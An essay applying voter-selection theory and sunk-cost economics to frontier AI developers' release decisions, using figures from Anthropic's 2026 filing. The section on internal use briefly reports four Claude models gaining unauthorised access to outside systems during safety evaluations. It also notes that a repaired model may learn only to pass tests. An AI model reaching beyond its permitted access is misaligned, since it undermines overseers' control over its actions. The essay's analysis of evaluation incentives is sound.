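# Sunk training costs and developers' reluctance to reject a finished frontier model

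## How choosing a candidate differs from releasing a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer trains it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and sell access to them. A finished model has completed its main training and awaits a decision on release, which the company that built it usually makes itself. Rejecting the model means deciding not to release it, whether the company then discards it, retrains it or keeps it for its own staff.

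Deciding whether to release a model is a form of screening, the use of tests or observation to separate acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones. Voters also screen when they look at an incumbent's record and decide whether to keep or replace the incumbent, and political scientists have worked out fairly exactly when they should do each. Their answer is a useful baseline because a voter loses almost nothing by rejecting a candidate. A developer that rejects a model it has just trained loses time and expected sales, and it cannot recover what it spent on training.

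### Selection and sanctioning

James Fearon defined accountability in his 1999 book chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*. One person is accountable to another if both understand that the first must act in some way on the second's behalf, and if formal or informal rules let the second reward or punish the first for how she does it. Economists call the first person the agent and the second the principal. Employees are accountable to their employers in this sense, as are chief executives to their boards and elected politicians to their electorates.

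Voters have one instrument, the vote, which they can use for sanctioning or selection. Sanctioning means deterring bad conduct by punishing it. Voters set a standard and vote out incumbents who fall short, relying on the fear of losing office to keep them honest. Selection means choosing a good type of politician. Some politicians would govern well whatever their incentives and others would not, so voters study past conduct mainly as evidence of which type a candidate is.

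The two uses of elections, punishing misconduct and selecting good politicians, can conflict. By election day the misconduct is over, and a forward-looking voter will choose whichever candidate she expects to do better from then on. If the incumbent has broken her standard but she still thinks he is likelier to govern well than the challenger, she will keep him, and a politician who foresees this has less reason to respect the standard. The conflict would disappear if all politicians were alike, because the challenger would be just as good and she would lose nothing by voting the incumbent out. Fearon thought selection better described what elections do, partly because voters believe they can observe and interpret so little of what politicians do.

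More recent theory has softened the opposition. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) credit Fearon with popularising the selection view, then build a model in which voters can use the same vote both to select good politicians and to discourage shirking. Good politicians always exert effort, opportunists like office and dislike effort, and voters see only noisy signals of performance. If effort is only a small burden, the signals are precise and politicians are patient, opportunists work in every period in one equilibrium, but shirking recurs for ever in others. If those conditions fail, no equilibrium delivers constant effort from the start. Yet in every equilibrium voters eventually remove each opportunist and settle permanently on a good politician. This process of repeated replacement requires that voters lose little by replacing an officeholder, which Kartik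 and colleagues assume.

### The voter's rule with a price on replacement

Fearon's forward-looking voter keeps the incumbent only if *q*, her current estimate of his quality, is at least *r*, the quality she expects of a challenger. To take invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, suppose she expects 0.6 from a challenger and rates the incumbent at 0.59. Because switching is free, she replaces him, even though the gap is tiny and 0.59 may be quite respectable.

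Now let replacement cost her something, an amount *c* in the same units as quality. A challenger is worth only *r* − *c* to her once she has paid for the change, so she keeps the incumbent whenever

*q* ≥ *r* − *c*.

With *c* at 0.2, the bar drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The voter is right to keep an incumbent who falls between those two values, even though the challenger would be better. The cost term has a precedent in political science. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the voter compares the effort she expects from the incumbent with the effort she expects from a newcomer, less a replacement cost. They include the cost mainly to show that their results do not depend on voters being indifferent between the two, and they require it to be smaller than both the chance that a newcomer is good and the chance that he is not.

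The cost also changes how much bad news it takes to remove someone. Let quality now stand for the probability that a politician is the good type, and let the incumbent and the challenger both start at 0.6. Each year there is a review, which a good politician passes 70% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time (invented numbers again). After one failed review the voter's estimate of the incumbent falls to

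(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.43.

This estimate is below 0.6, so a voter with no switching cost replaces the incumbent immediately. It is above 0.4, so a voter with a switching cost of 0.2 keeps him. A second failure lowers the estimate to about 0.27, and either voter would then replace him. The test and the incumbent's record are the same in both cases, but the switching cost allows him one more failure before he is replaced.

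A large enough cost makes the review pointless. If good politicians are scarce and the voter expects only 0.15 from a challenger, a cost of 0.2 puts the bar below zero, and no record is bad enough to justify a change. Myerson (2006), in *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy*, described such a trap, in which voters keep corrupt leaders because any new leader would probably govern corruptly too. Kartik and colleagues attribute the failure to replacement costs that are large relative to the probability of getting a good politician.

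The rule counts only forward value, meaning what a decision will earn or cost from now on. So *c* should exclude sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that can't be recovered whether the incumbent stays or leaves. If the whole 0.2 turned out to be past spending, the bar should return to 0.6. Leaving it at 0.4 would be a mistake unless the selector faced a real future cost of 0.2, and an outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether that was the case.

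### Whether voters really pay nothing

Replacing officeholders does have drawbacks for a society. Parties spend money and years on finding and promoting candidates, and a defeated incumbent takes his experience with him. The disruption can also extend to unelected officials. Kartik and colleagues cite evidence from Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) linking political turnover to the replacement of bureaucrats and to poor performance.

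Very little of this cost falls on the individual voter. The party spent its own money, not hers. She does bear the loss of experience, as worse government for a while, but a sensible estimate of the challenger already allows for that. (A novice who will need a year to learn the job should get a lower *r*, and adding the same loss to *c* would count it twice.) She also shares the consequences with the whole electorate, and her ballot almost never decides the result. Most importantly, when she turns against the incumbent, there is already a rival on the ballot, and somebody else has paid for the recruitment and preparation. It is therefore fair to put her personal cost near zero, though turnover still has a cost for the country.

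A developer whose finished model does badly on a safety test resembles a voter much less than it resembles a party that learns something damaging about its own nominee a month before polling day. The party chose the nominee and paid for his campaign, has no substitute ready, and knows more about the problem than the voters do.

### How a model comes up for release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers and hired data workers first collect and clean the training data. The developer then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples, in the first and largest-scale stage of learning. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others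 rent from computing providers. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still largely unrefined.

A developer can make several finished models from one base model. It does so in the third stage, post-training, which needs less computing power and much more human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on selected examples of the work it should do. In reinforcement learning, it rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. During training it saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It can go back to a checkpoint if later training goes wrong, and it often tests an earlier checkpoint than the one it releases.

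The next stage is system integration, in which the developer combines the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful content. The developer then deploys the system externally, to customers or the public, or internally, for its own use. After deployment, the developer monitors the system and updates it, usually by further fine-tuning, which avoids repeating the full pretraining.

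This list includes no separate stage in which people who had no part in building the completed model examine it. Testing is part of post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and tests until the results meet the desired specifications. This is a normal way to engineer a product, but it means that the people who ask whether to release the model have usually already spent some time getting it to pass. The developer's management decides whether to release it between integration and deployment.

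### What changes when the developer is the selector

The keep-or-replace rule and its cost term both come from political science. Kartik and colleagues say their reasoning also applies to company boards, patients choosing health-care providers and bureaucracies, but they do not list AI. Fearon was writing about politicians. Treating a finished model as the candidate and its developer as the voter extends their work, and the analogy is poor in some respects.

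Selection carries over from elections to model releases better than sanctioning does. Refusing to release a bad model keeps it out of use but does not obviously deter the next model from behaving badly, though it might well deter the people who build that model. The rewards and penalties of reinforcement learning are not sanctions in Fearon's sense either, because they alter the candidate itself, and voters cannot change a politician in this way.

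The available replacements also differ. In Kartik and colleagues' model, replacement always puts a new politician in office, drawn from an unlimited pool. A developer that rejects its new model falls back on the previous one, which customers are already using, or waits for one that does not yet exist. If the fault arose after pretraining, the developer may be able to make a substitute fairly quickly by going back to the base model or an earlier checkpoint. If the fault lies in the base model, a substitute takes much longer. The politician being judged also has a record in office, which his challenger lacks, whereas a new model has no record of use and the previous one does. The developer therefore has to rely on tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

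Three further differences affect whether the developer's screen can work. One is that the selector has paid for the candidate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That money is sunk by the time of the decision, but the sales and the lead over competitors that the developer would forfeit by rejecting the model are not, so they count towards *c*. This makes the developer an interested selector, one that decides whether a candidate passes and gains if it does. Suppose again that the expected quality of the alternative is 0.6, and that *c* is 0.2 for the company but only 0.05 for the public, which merely waits a little longer for a better product. The company's bar is then 0.4 and the public's is 0.55, so the company would release a model rated 0.5 against the public's interest, even if that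 rating were correct.

A developer builds the model it is deciding whether to release. Kartik and colleagues treat politicians as independent draws, so a voter who discovers that the incumbent is bad learns nothing about the next one. But successive models from the same company share data, methods and often a base model, so a failed test is also evidence against the replacement. If the developer's expectation of the next attempt falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the bar for the present model falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The more a fault seems to come from the whole development process, the less the developer gains by rejecting any one model, which is a milder form of Myerson's trap. Unlike a voter, the developer can try to repair the model, but the repaired model may have learned little beyond how to pass the test.

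Finally, a developer runs its own tests, whereas a voter learns about a politician from journalists, courts and opposition parties, some of whom have good reason to look for faults. In the formal model, neither the voter nor the politician can change how precise the signals are. A developer chooses which tests to run, on which checkpoint and for how long, and it largely controls what others learn about the results. Outsiders know little about how companies evaluate most of their advanced models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and even less about systems that companies use only internally. In the worked example, a bad politician failed his review 60% of the time and a good one 30%. For a finished model, the corresponding rates depend on choices made by the company that will lose money if the model fails.

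## What a developer loses by rejecting a finished model

In the keep-or-replace rule, *c* stood for the cost of rejecting a candidate, and its value was invented. For an AI developer, some parts of *c* can now be roughly estimated. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had to publish its accounts in order to sell shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The main document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that an amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results and a total for the company's contractual commitments.

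A developer that rejects a finished model loses sales while the model stays unreleased, needs time and compute to make a replacement, and may lose standing with customers and investors. The money it has already spent on compute and staff is a sunk cost and does not belong in *c*, though it may influence the decision anyway. It is still worth measuring, if only to compare it with the other losses.

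### Compute and staff already spent

Outsiders estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying the number of chips the developer used by the hours they ran and the hourly rental price per chip. For GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With middle values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run comes to about $370 million. The three low values together give about $130 million and the three high ones about $1.2 billion, though either extreme would require all three middle values to be wrong in the same direction.

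This figure covers only the final training run, which directly produced the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only about $500 million of that, or 9.6%, to the final runs of released models. The other 90% went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and unreleased models. The $5 billion total is approximate because it relies partly on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year.

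Denain and Wu found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Three companies are a small sample and each estimate has a wide margin of error, but in all three the final runs were a minority of the spending.

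This split limits how much one rejection can waste. If OpenAI had discarded every model in the 2024 estimate, it would have lost final runs that used about a tenth of its research compute, and discarding one model would have wasted less. Most of the remaining compute produced knowledge and data that OpenAI could reuse, although some experiments would have been useful only for the discarded model. However, Denain and Wu count a run toward the 10% only if the developer released the resulting model, so a rejected model's run would fall into the other 90%. Some of that 90% may already have gone to finished models that OpenAI decided against, and the published totals do not list them separately.

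The proportion may also have changed since. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, but the final training run for GPT-5, that year's flagship, used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

There is no reliable public figure for the cost of training any closed model (one whose developer keeps the trained parameters private) released in 2026. Anthropic tells investors that training runs can last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, and that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It does not disclose how it divides its computing power between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went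 on training, research and its own use of Claude. If final training runs took between 10% and 23% of that $5.93 billion, as at the other three companies, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion, spread over several models. This is a guess about scale, and Anthropic may divide its spending quite differently.

Staff costs are even harder to assign to a model. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the blogger thezvi's review of the filing. Many researchers work on several models at once, so any division of their salaries between those models would be arbitrary.

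### Why the accounts would show no write-off

When a company builds a factory, it records the factory as an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. If it closes the factory early, it must record the remaining value as a loss, called a write-off. By contrast, under US accounting rules, a company generally counts research and development spending as an expense when it occurs, because it can't yet be sure the research will pay off.

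Anthropic's R&D expenses include the compute it uses for training. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as recognising its compute expenses "as compute becomes available to us". Under that accounting treatment, Anthropic has already charged the cost of a training run against its profits by the time it finishes the model. Rejecting the model causes no separate write-off because there is no asset left to reduce. Anthropic also leases large amounts of equipment, which can put assets on its books. Those assets are computers, though, and Anthropic can use them to train something else.

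Suppose a company spends $400 million on a training run between April and June and rejects the model in August. The $400 million lowers its second-quarter profit whether or not it releases the model. Rejecting the model lowers its third-quarter sales, but outsiders can't know what those sales would otherwise have been. The managers therefore have no embarrassing charge to announce, which removes one possible reason for reluctance. Without such a charge, investors and regulators can't tell from the accounts how often a developer rejects a model.

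### Sales forgone while the model waits

Financial Express reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If Anthropic had delayed one model for a week, it could have kept selling its existing models, so it would have lost only the extra revenue from the new one. That loss would have been at most about $1.3 billion, unless the new model would have more than doubled the company's sales.

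The true loss is the difference between what Anthropic would earn with the new model and without it, and most customers can keep using older ones. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the filing shows that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, but this mainly shows how quickly customers switch to a newer model once it is available. They might well have kept buying the old one otherwise. The 80% also covers several models, and Anthropic released two, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in September alone.

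Revenue growth suggests a lower estimate. Average weekly revenue rose by about $415 million between the second and third quarters. If all of that increase came from newly released models, and sales of older models would have stayed steady without them, releasing nothing new would have cost Anthropic about $415 million a week, a third of the upper bound. Some of the growth presumably came from new customers who would have bought an older model, so holding back a single release should have cost even less.

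Profit is also smaller than revenue. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The table below applies the lower margin to third-quarter revenue. The percentages in the first column are invented.

| Share of sales lost during the delay | Revenue forgone per week | Left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing |
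|---|---|---|
| 5% | $65 million | $43 million |
| 10% | $130 million | $86 million |
| 30% | $390 million | $258 million |
| 100% | $1.3 billion | $860 million |

A shortage of chips can reduce these losses or add to them. Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it can supply. If it holds back a new model, it can recover part of the loss by using the chips to serve customers of older models or do research. But a newer model may be cheaper to run. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price and partly through better efficiency. A company that is short of chips and delays a more efficient model gives up the extra customers it could have served with the same hardware.

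A developer loses more by rejecting a model if a rival has overtaken it. While a developer still sells the best model available, its customers have little reason to leave, and a week's delay may cost it very little. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to about 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes largely to a period when users disliked several Claude releases and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that the summer months depress usage. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that its growth accelerated after it launched Astra and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. OpenAI was raising money at the time and had also cut prices on its cheaper models, so this is weak evidence of what the launch alone earned. Together the two accounts make it plausible that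 being behind is expensive, although Anthropic's sales still rose by nearly half in its bad quarter.

A developer can't fully make up a delay later. If a model sells well for about six months before a successor takes over, a four-week delay removes 15% of that time, unless the successor slips as well. Prices are falling too. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data in which the price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, or roughly 15% a month. That average probably exaggerates the decline for the strongest models, since Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by only 20% in September. Still, a late model will probably sell for less than it would have on time.

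### Time and compute for a replacement

If a developer rejects a model instead of delaying it, the sales gap lasts until a substitute is ready. A substitute that reuses the base model costs much less than one that needs a new base model. Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI had built its early reasoning models from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. To estimate their cost, it assumed that the further training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the base model. If the base run cost $370 million, the further training would cost about $4 million to $110 million. The range describes models from 2024, and developers have probably put more compute into post-training since.

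If the fault is in the base model, the developer needs another training run of roughly the original scale. For GPT-4.5, this would have taken roughly three to five and a half months, before post-training and testing. Under the table's 10% assumption, a 13-week gap costs Anthropic about $1.1 billion after expenses, and a 26-week gap about $2.2 billion. The $1.1 billion is three times the middle estimate for the cost of GPT-4.5's final run. This comparison mixes two companies and relies on an invented percentage, but it suggests that future sales can matter more than the sunk cost. A developer could therefore be very reluctant to reject a model even if it ignores the money already spent.

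GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI, inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, thinks this was partly because a larger effort would have taken longer and OpenAI was under strong market pressure. If that is right, OpenAI preferred an earlier release to a more heavily trained model.

A large developer has often already bought the compute for a second attempt. As of 30 September, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. The National Law Review reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, although it will be able to leave a large contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Rejecting a model doesn't change these commitments,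 so they don't belong in *c*.

The cost of a second run is the other work the chips would have done. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use averaged at least $230 million a week in the first half of the year. If a repeat run used a fifth of the capacity behind that spending for twelve weeks, it would displace about $550 million of other work. Waiting for a model already in development would avoid much of this cost but lengthen the gap in sales.

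The commitments do add to the pressure in another way, because Anthropic says it must expand its revenue rapidly to pay for them. A company in its position therefore has good reason to fear a long period of weak growth. But it could easily afford to reject one model. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts its cash after the share sale at about $230 billion, and a loss of $2 billion would be less than 1% of that.

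### Standing with customers and investors

Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, though none supplied more than 10%. Losing a few large buyers to a rival could therefore cost more than the general loss of sales in the table.

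Some customers do switch quickly. On the developer platform Vercel, open models, which anyone can download, handled 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Spending shifted much less, and Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of it, according to Yeni Şafak. The same report cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. By that estimate, if a developer level with the frontier releases nothing for four months, free models will be about as good as its own.

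Customers may also leave after a harmful release. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic warns in its filing that it could lose customers and revenue if its models are misused, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These losses already lower *q*, the expected quality of the model under review, so *c* should exclude them.

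Investors' reaction is hard to estimate. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company shared details of its finances with them. That $500 billion cut is far larger than any plausible training bill, but it had nothing to do with a rejected model, and the valuations were private estimates made before the shares had a market price. They still show how strongly investors respond to news about growth. If investors took a rejection as a sign of slower growth, the paper loss could be far larger than the lost sales.

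Shareholders would have limited power to punish the managers responsible. Anthropic's co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, 2026), and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and does not expect to sell more soon, so a low share price would not immediately leave it short of money.

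Yet the people with this protection also own shares. The Irish Times puts each co-founder's paper fortune at more than $20 billion, so a 1% fall in the share price would reduce it by more than $200 million. Chief executive Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The voting structure makes that promise easier to keep, but the co-founders still have a personal financial stake in the share price.

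Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that safety can reduce its sales. It warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". It also says it must judge when a model has had enough testing for release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so these warnings are poor evidence of how large the costs are. Thezvi thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because the company wanted to sound normal to investors.

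Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a new frontier base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. But a company that pauses before pretraining has no finished model to give up, and it can use the chips for something else in the meantime.

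### What survives a rejection

A developer that rejects a finished model still has most of what went into it:

- It keeps the base model and the earlier checkpoints.
- It keeps the training data, including the examples and human judgements it paid for during post-training. It may have to remove some if they caused the problem.
- It keeps what it learned from its experiments. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who knows what works could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. The developer itself is in an even better position to do so, since it has the complete records, including those of the failures.
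- It can train smaller models on the rejected model's answers, a technique called distillation. MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose, according to a disclosure by Anthropic that Denain and Wu cite. A developer can do the same with its own unreleased model, though the smaller model may pick up some of the larger one's faults.
- It can let its own staff use the model, for example to write software or to help with research on the next one.

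Internal use could be worth a great deal. Thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that reading, a strong model that customers never see could still help the developer release its next product sooner, which for some models might recover much of the loss from not releasing them. But the developer gets this benefit only if the model is safe enough for its own staff to use. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during safety evaluations, after a testing partner mistakenly left them connected to the internet. If a developer rejects a model for behaving this way, it may have to give up internal use as well, and the rejection then costs much more than withholding the model from customers.

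## Why money already spent can still sway the decision

A developer deciding what to do with a finished model should compare the future consequences of releasing it with those of fixing or replacing it. The money spent on training is a sunk cost, and treating it as a reason to release the model is the sunk-cost fallacy. But past spending can also influence managers for reasons that involve no mistake, or at least none from their own point of view, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether managers committed the fallacy or had such reasons.

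### A release rule in dollars

The voter's keep-or-replace rule measured everything in units of quality. For a company it is easier to use money. Let *V* be the forward value of release, meaning what the developer will earn from the model if nothing goes wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the model is unsafe (for the voter *q* stood for quality, so a high *q* is now bad news), and let *L* be the developer's loss if it is. *R* is the value of fixing or replacing the model, after subtracting the sales lost in the meantime and the cost of the extra work. The developer should release the model if

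*V* − *qL* > *R*,

which is the same as saying that *q* must be below (*V* − *R*) / *L*. The training cost, *K*, does not appear. Subtracting it from both sides would change nothing.

Suppose *V* is $3 billion, *R* is $2 billion and *L* is $5 billion (all invented). The developer should then release the model if *q* is below 0.20. At a *q* of 0.15, release is worth $2.25 billion on average, which is $250 million more than the alternative. At 0.25, release is worth $250 million less than the alternative.

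Now suppose that training cost $1 billion and that the managers, who hate to see it wasted, add a fifth of that, $200 million, to the value they place on release. Their limit rises to 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. They make the wrong choice for the company only if *q* lies between 0.20 and 0.24, and the error costs it at most $200 million on average.

The $5 billion covers only the developer's own losses, for example from lawsuits and departing customers. Suppose the harm to everyone, including the developer, is $50 billion, and the public values release and replacement at the same $3 billion and $2 billion. The public's limit is then 1 / 50 = 0.02. If a model has a *q* of 0.10, releasing it is worth $500 million more to the developer than replacing it, so even a developer with no sunk-cost bias would release it. For the public, releasing it is $4 billion worse than replacing it.

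On these figures, the harm that the developer does not pay for matters far more than the sunk-cost error. Other figures could change the proportions:

| Figures | Developer's limit on *q* | Limit with a fifth of *K* counted | Public's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Harm to everyone is $6 billion | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Training cost is $5 billion | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
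| Release is worth only $2.1 billion | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

If the developer bears most of the harm itself, the bias and the uncompensated harm distort the decision by about the same amount. The bias adds 0.2*K*/*L* to the limit however good the model is, so it raises the correct limit most, proportionally, when release and replacement are worth nearly the same, as in the last row, where the limit triples.

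Theory gives some support to the idea that developers ignore part of the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In the basic version, only those firms pay for accidents, and the provider benefits from making its model safer only through the fees it negotiates. It may invest too little in safety because those fees don't cover the whole benefit. The paper models spending on safety, not the decision to release, and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The gap between *L* and the total harm is probably widest for those risks, since no company could pay for a catastrophe.

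### When past spending matters for a good reason

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that responding to sunk costs is rational in a broad range of situations. Their reasons were that past spending can carry information, that it can affect someone's reputation, and that people have limited money and time.

The money constraint is the simplest reason. A developer that has $1.5 billion and spends $1 billion of it on a training run has $500 million left. If a second run would cost $800 million, it must borrow or sell shares, perhaps on bad terms, and this lowers *R*. If *R* is $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion, the limit on *q* rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the developer is right, from its own point of view, to accept a riskier model. This could well apply to a small company, but it hardly applies to a large developer that can pay for a second run out of its own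 funds. The cost of the first run also helps a developer forecast the cost of a second, but *R* already includes that forecast, so a manager who also cites the billion already spent as a reason to accept the model is counting it twice.

Reputation works differently because the person who decides may have interests that the company doesn't share. A manager who approved a training run and then recommends rejecting the result in effect tells the board that the run was a poor investment. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut modelled this problem in their 1989 paper *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*. A manager who privately learns that a project is failing may continue it because dropping it would reveal his poor judgement. This can be rational for him, but it comes at the company's expense. A larger training bill presumably makes the admission more embarrassing, so *K* can affect the decision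 even if everyone involved understands sunk costs. At an AI developer, most of this pressure probably comes from inside the company. Rejecting a model produces no write-off in the accounts, so outside investors may never hear of it unless the company has already announced the launch.

Past spending can be informative because people usually pay more for things they expect more from. If they later forget their reasons, the price is a clue to what they expected. *Mnemonomics* (2011) explains the sunk-cost bias as a makeshift substitute for memory and reports an experiment with some support for this theory. A developer hardly needs the price as a clue because it can look up its original forecasts and has much newer evidence from its tests. High spending is also better evidence that a model is capable than that it is safe. A more capable model can often do more harm, so for some risks a high *K*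 is, if anything, a reason to raise *q* or *L*.

A company may also persist because starting again would be expensive. Suppose a firm is losing money in an industry whose future is uncertain. If it leaves and conditions improve, it must pay the entry costs again to return, so it may do better to wait. Economists call the ability to wait a real option. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, found that uncertainty discourages firms from leaving an industry, but only if the sunk costs of entering and leaving are large.

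This argument applies poorly to a finished model. A developer that withholds a model can store it cheaply and release it later if the test results improve. Release is harder to undo, especially if the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. So while the developer is unsure about safety, the value of keeping its options open is mostly a reason to wait. Waiting does cost it sales, and a model that rivals overtake in the meantime may no longer be worth releasing.

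### Philosophers who defend honouring sunk costs

Some philosophers have questioned whether it is a mistake to care about sunk costs. Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), pointed out that the tendency can be useful. Someone who wants to see more plays but knows he will feel too lazy to go can buy tickets in advance, so that his dislike of wasting money gets him to the theatre. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, replied that Nozick's criticisms fail and that the economists' doctrine of ignoring sunk costs stands. An economist can accept the theatre example, because the man is looking ahead when he buys the tickets and using a known weakness of his later self to get what he wants. The weakness is useful to him even though the price of the ticket is not a reason to go.

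Thomas Kelly's defence, in his 2004 paper *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*, is harder to answer. Kelly argued that what people do now can affect the significance of what they did earlier. If people have made great sacrifices for a cause, completing it can keep those sacrifices from having been in vain, and caring about that is not obviously irrational. Someone who cares about it may reasonably continue a project that they would not start today.

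People can justify almost anything by arguing that stopping would waste what has already been spent. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives an example of this error: some people opposed ending the Vietnam War before total victory because they thought doing so would waste the lives already lost.

Kelly's argument is strongest for a developer when applied to its researchers. Those who have worked on a model for two years may reasonably want the public to use it, and their employer may reasonably care about what they want. Satisfying that wish would be a benefit of release, so the developer could include it in *V* and weigh it against *qL*. The benefit would have to be very large to outweigh a serious danger, and releasing a model that then harmed people would hardly redeem the work. A bill for rented chips also doesn't seem like the kind of sacrifice Kelly had in mind.

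### Experiments with students, theatregoers and viewers

In one of the best-known tests of how often people honour sunk costs, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. They excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets the others used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not statistically significant.

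The season-ticket study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each comparison involved fewer than 40 people and was significant only on a one-sided test, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of price. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that buyers may have taken a higher price as a sign that the plays were better. The effect had also disappeared by the second half of the season, but a release decision usually comes soon after training, when any such effect should be near its strongest.

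Arkes and Blumer got a much larger effect by asking students to imagine a business decision. One group imagined they ran an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining money to finish their own plane. Another group imagined that the company had spent nothing, and that an employee had proposed using the last $1 million of the research budget to build such a plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

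A plane that costs $1 million might sound like an inferior product, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the second question with a budget of $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed. But the students were now comparing $10 million of new spending with the much smaller sum needed to finish a nearly complete project. Neither version of the question changes only the past spending. The gap is so large that sunk costs probably explain a good part of it, but the experiment can't show how much.

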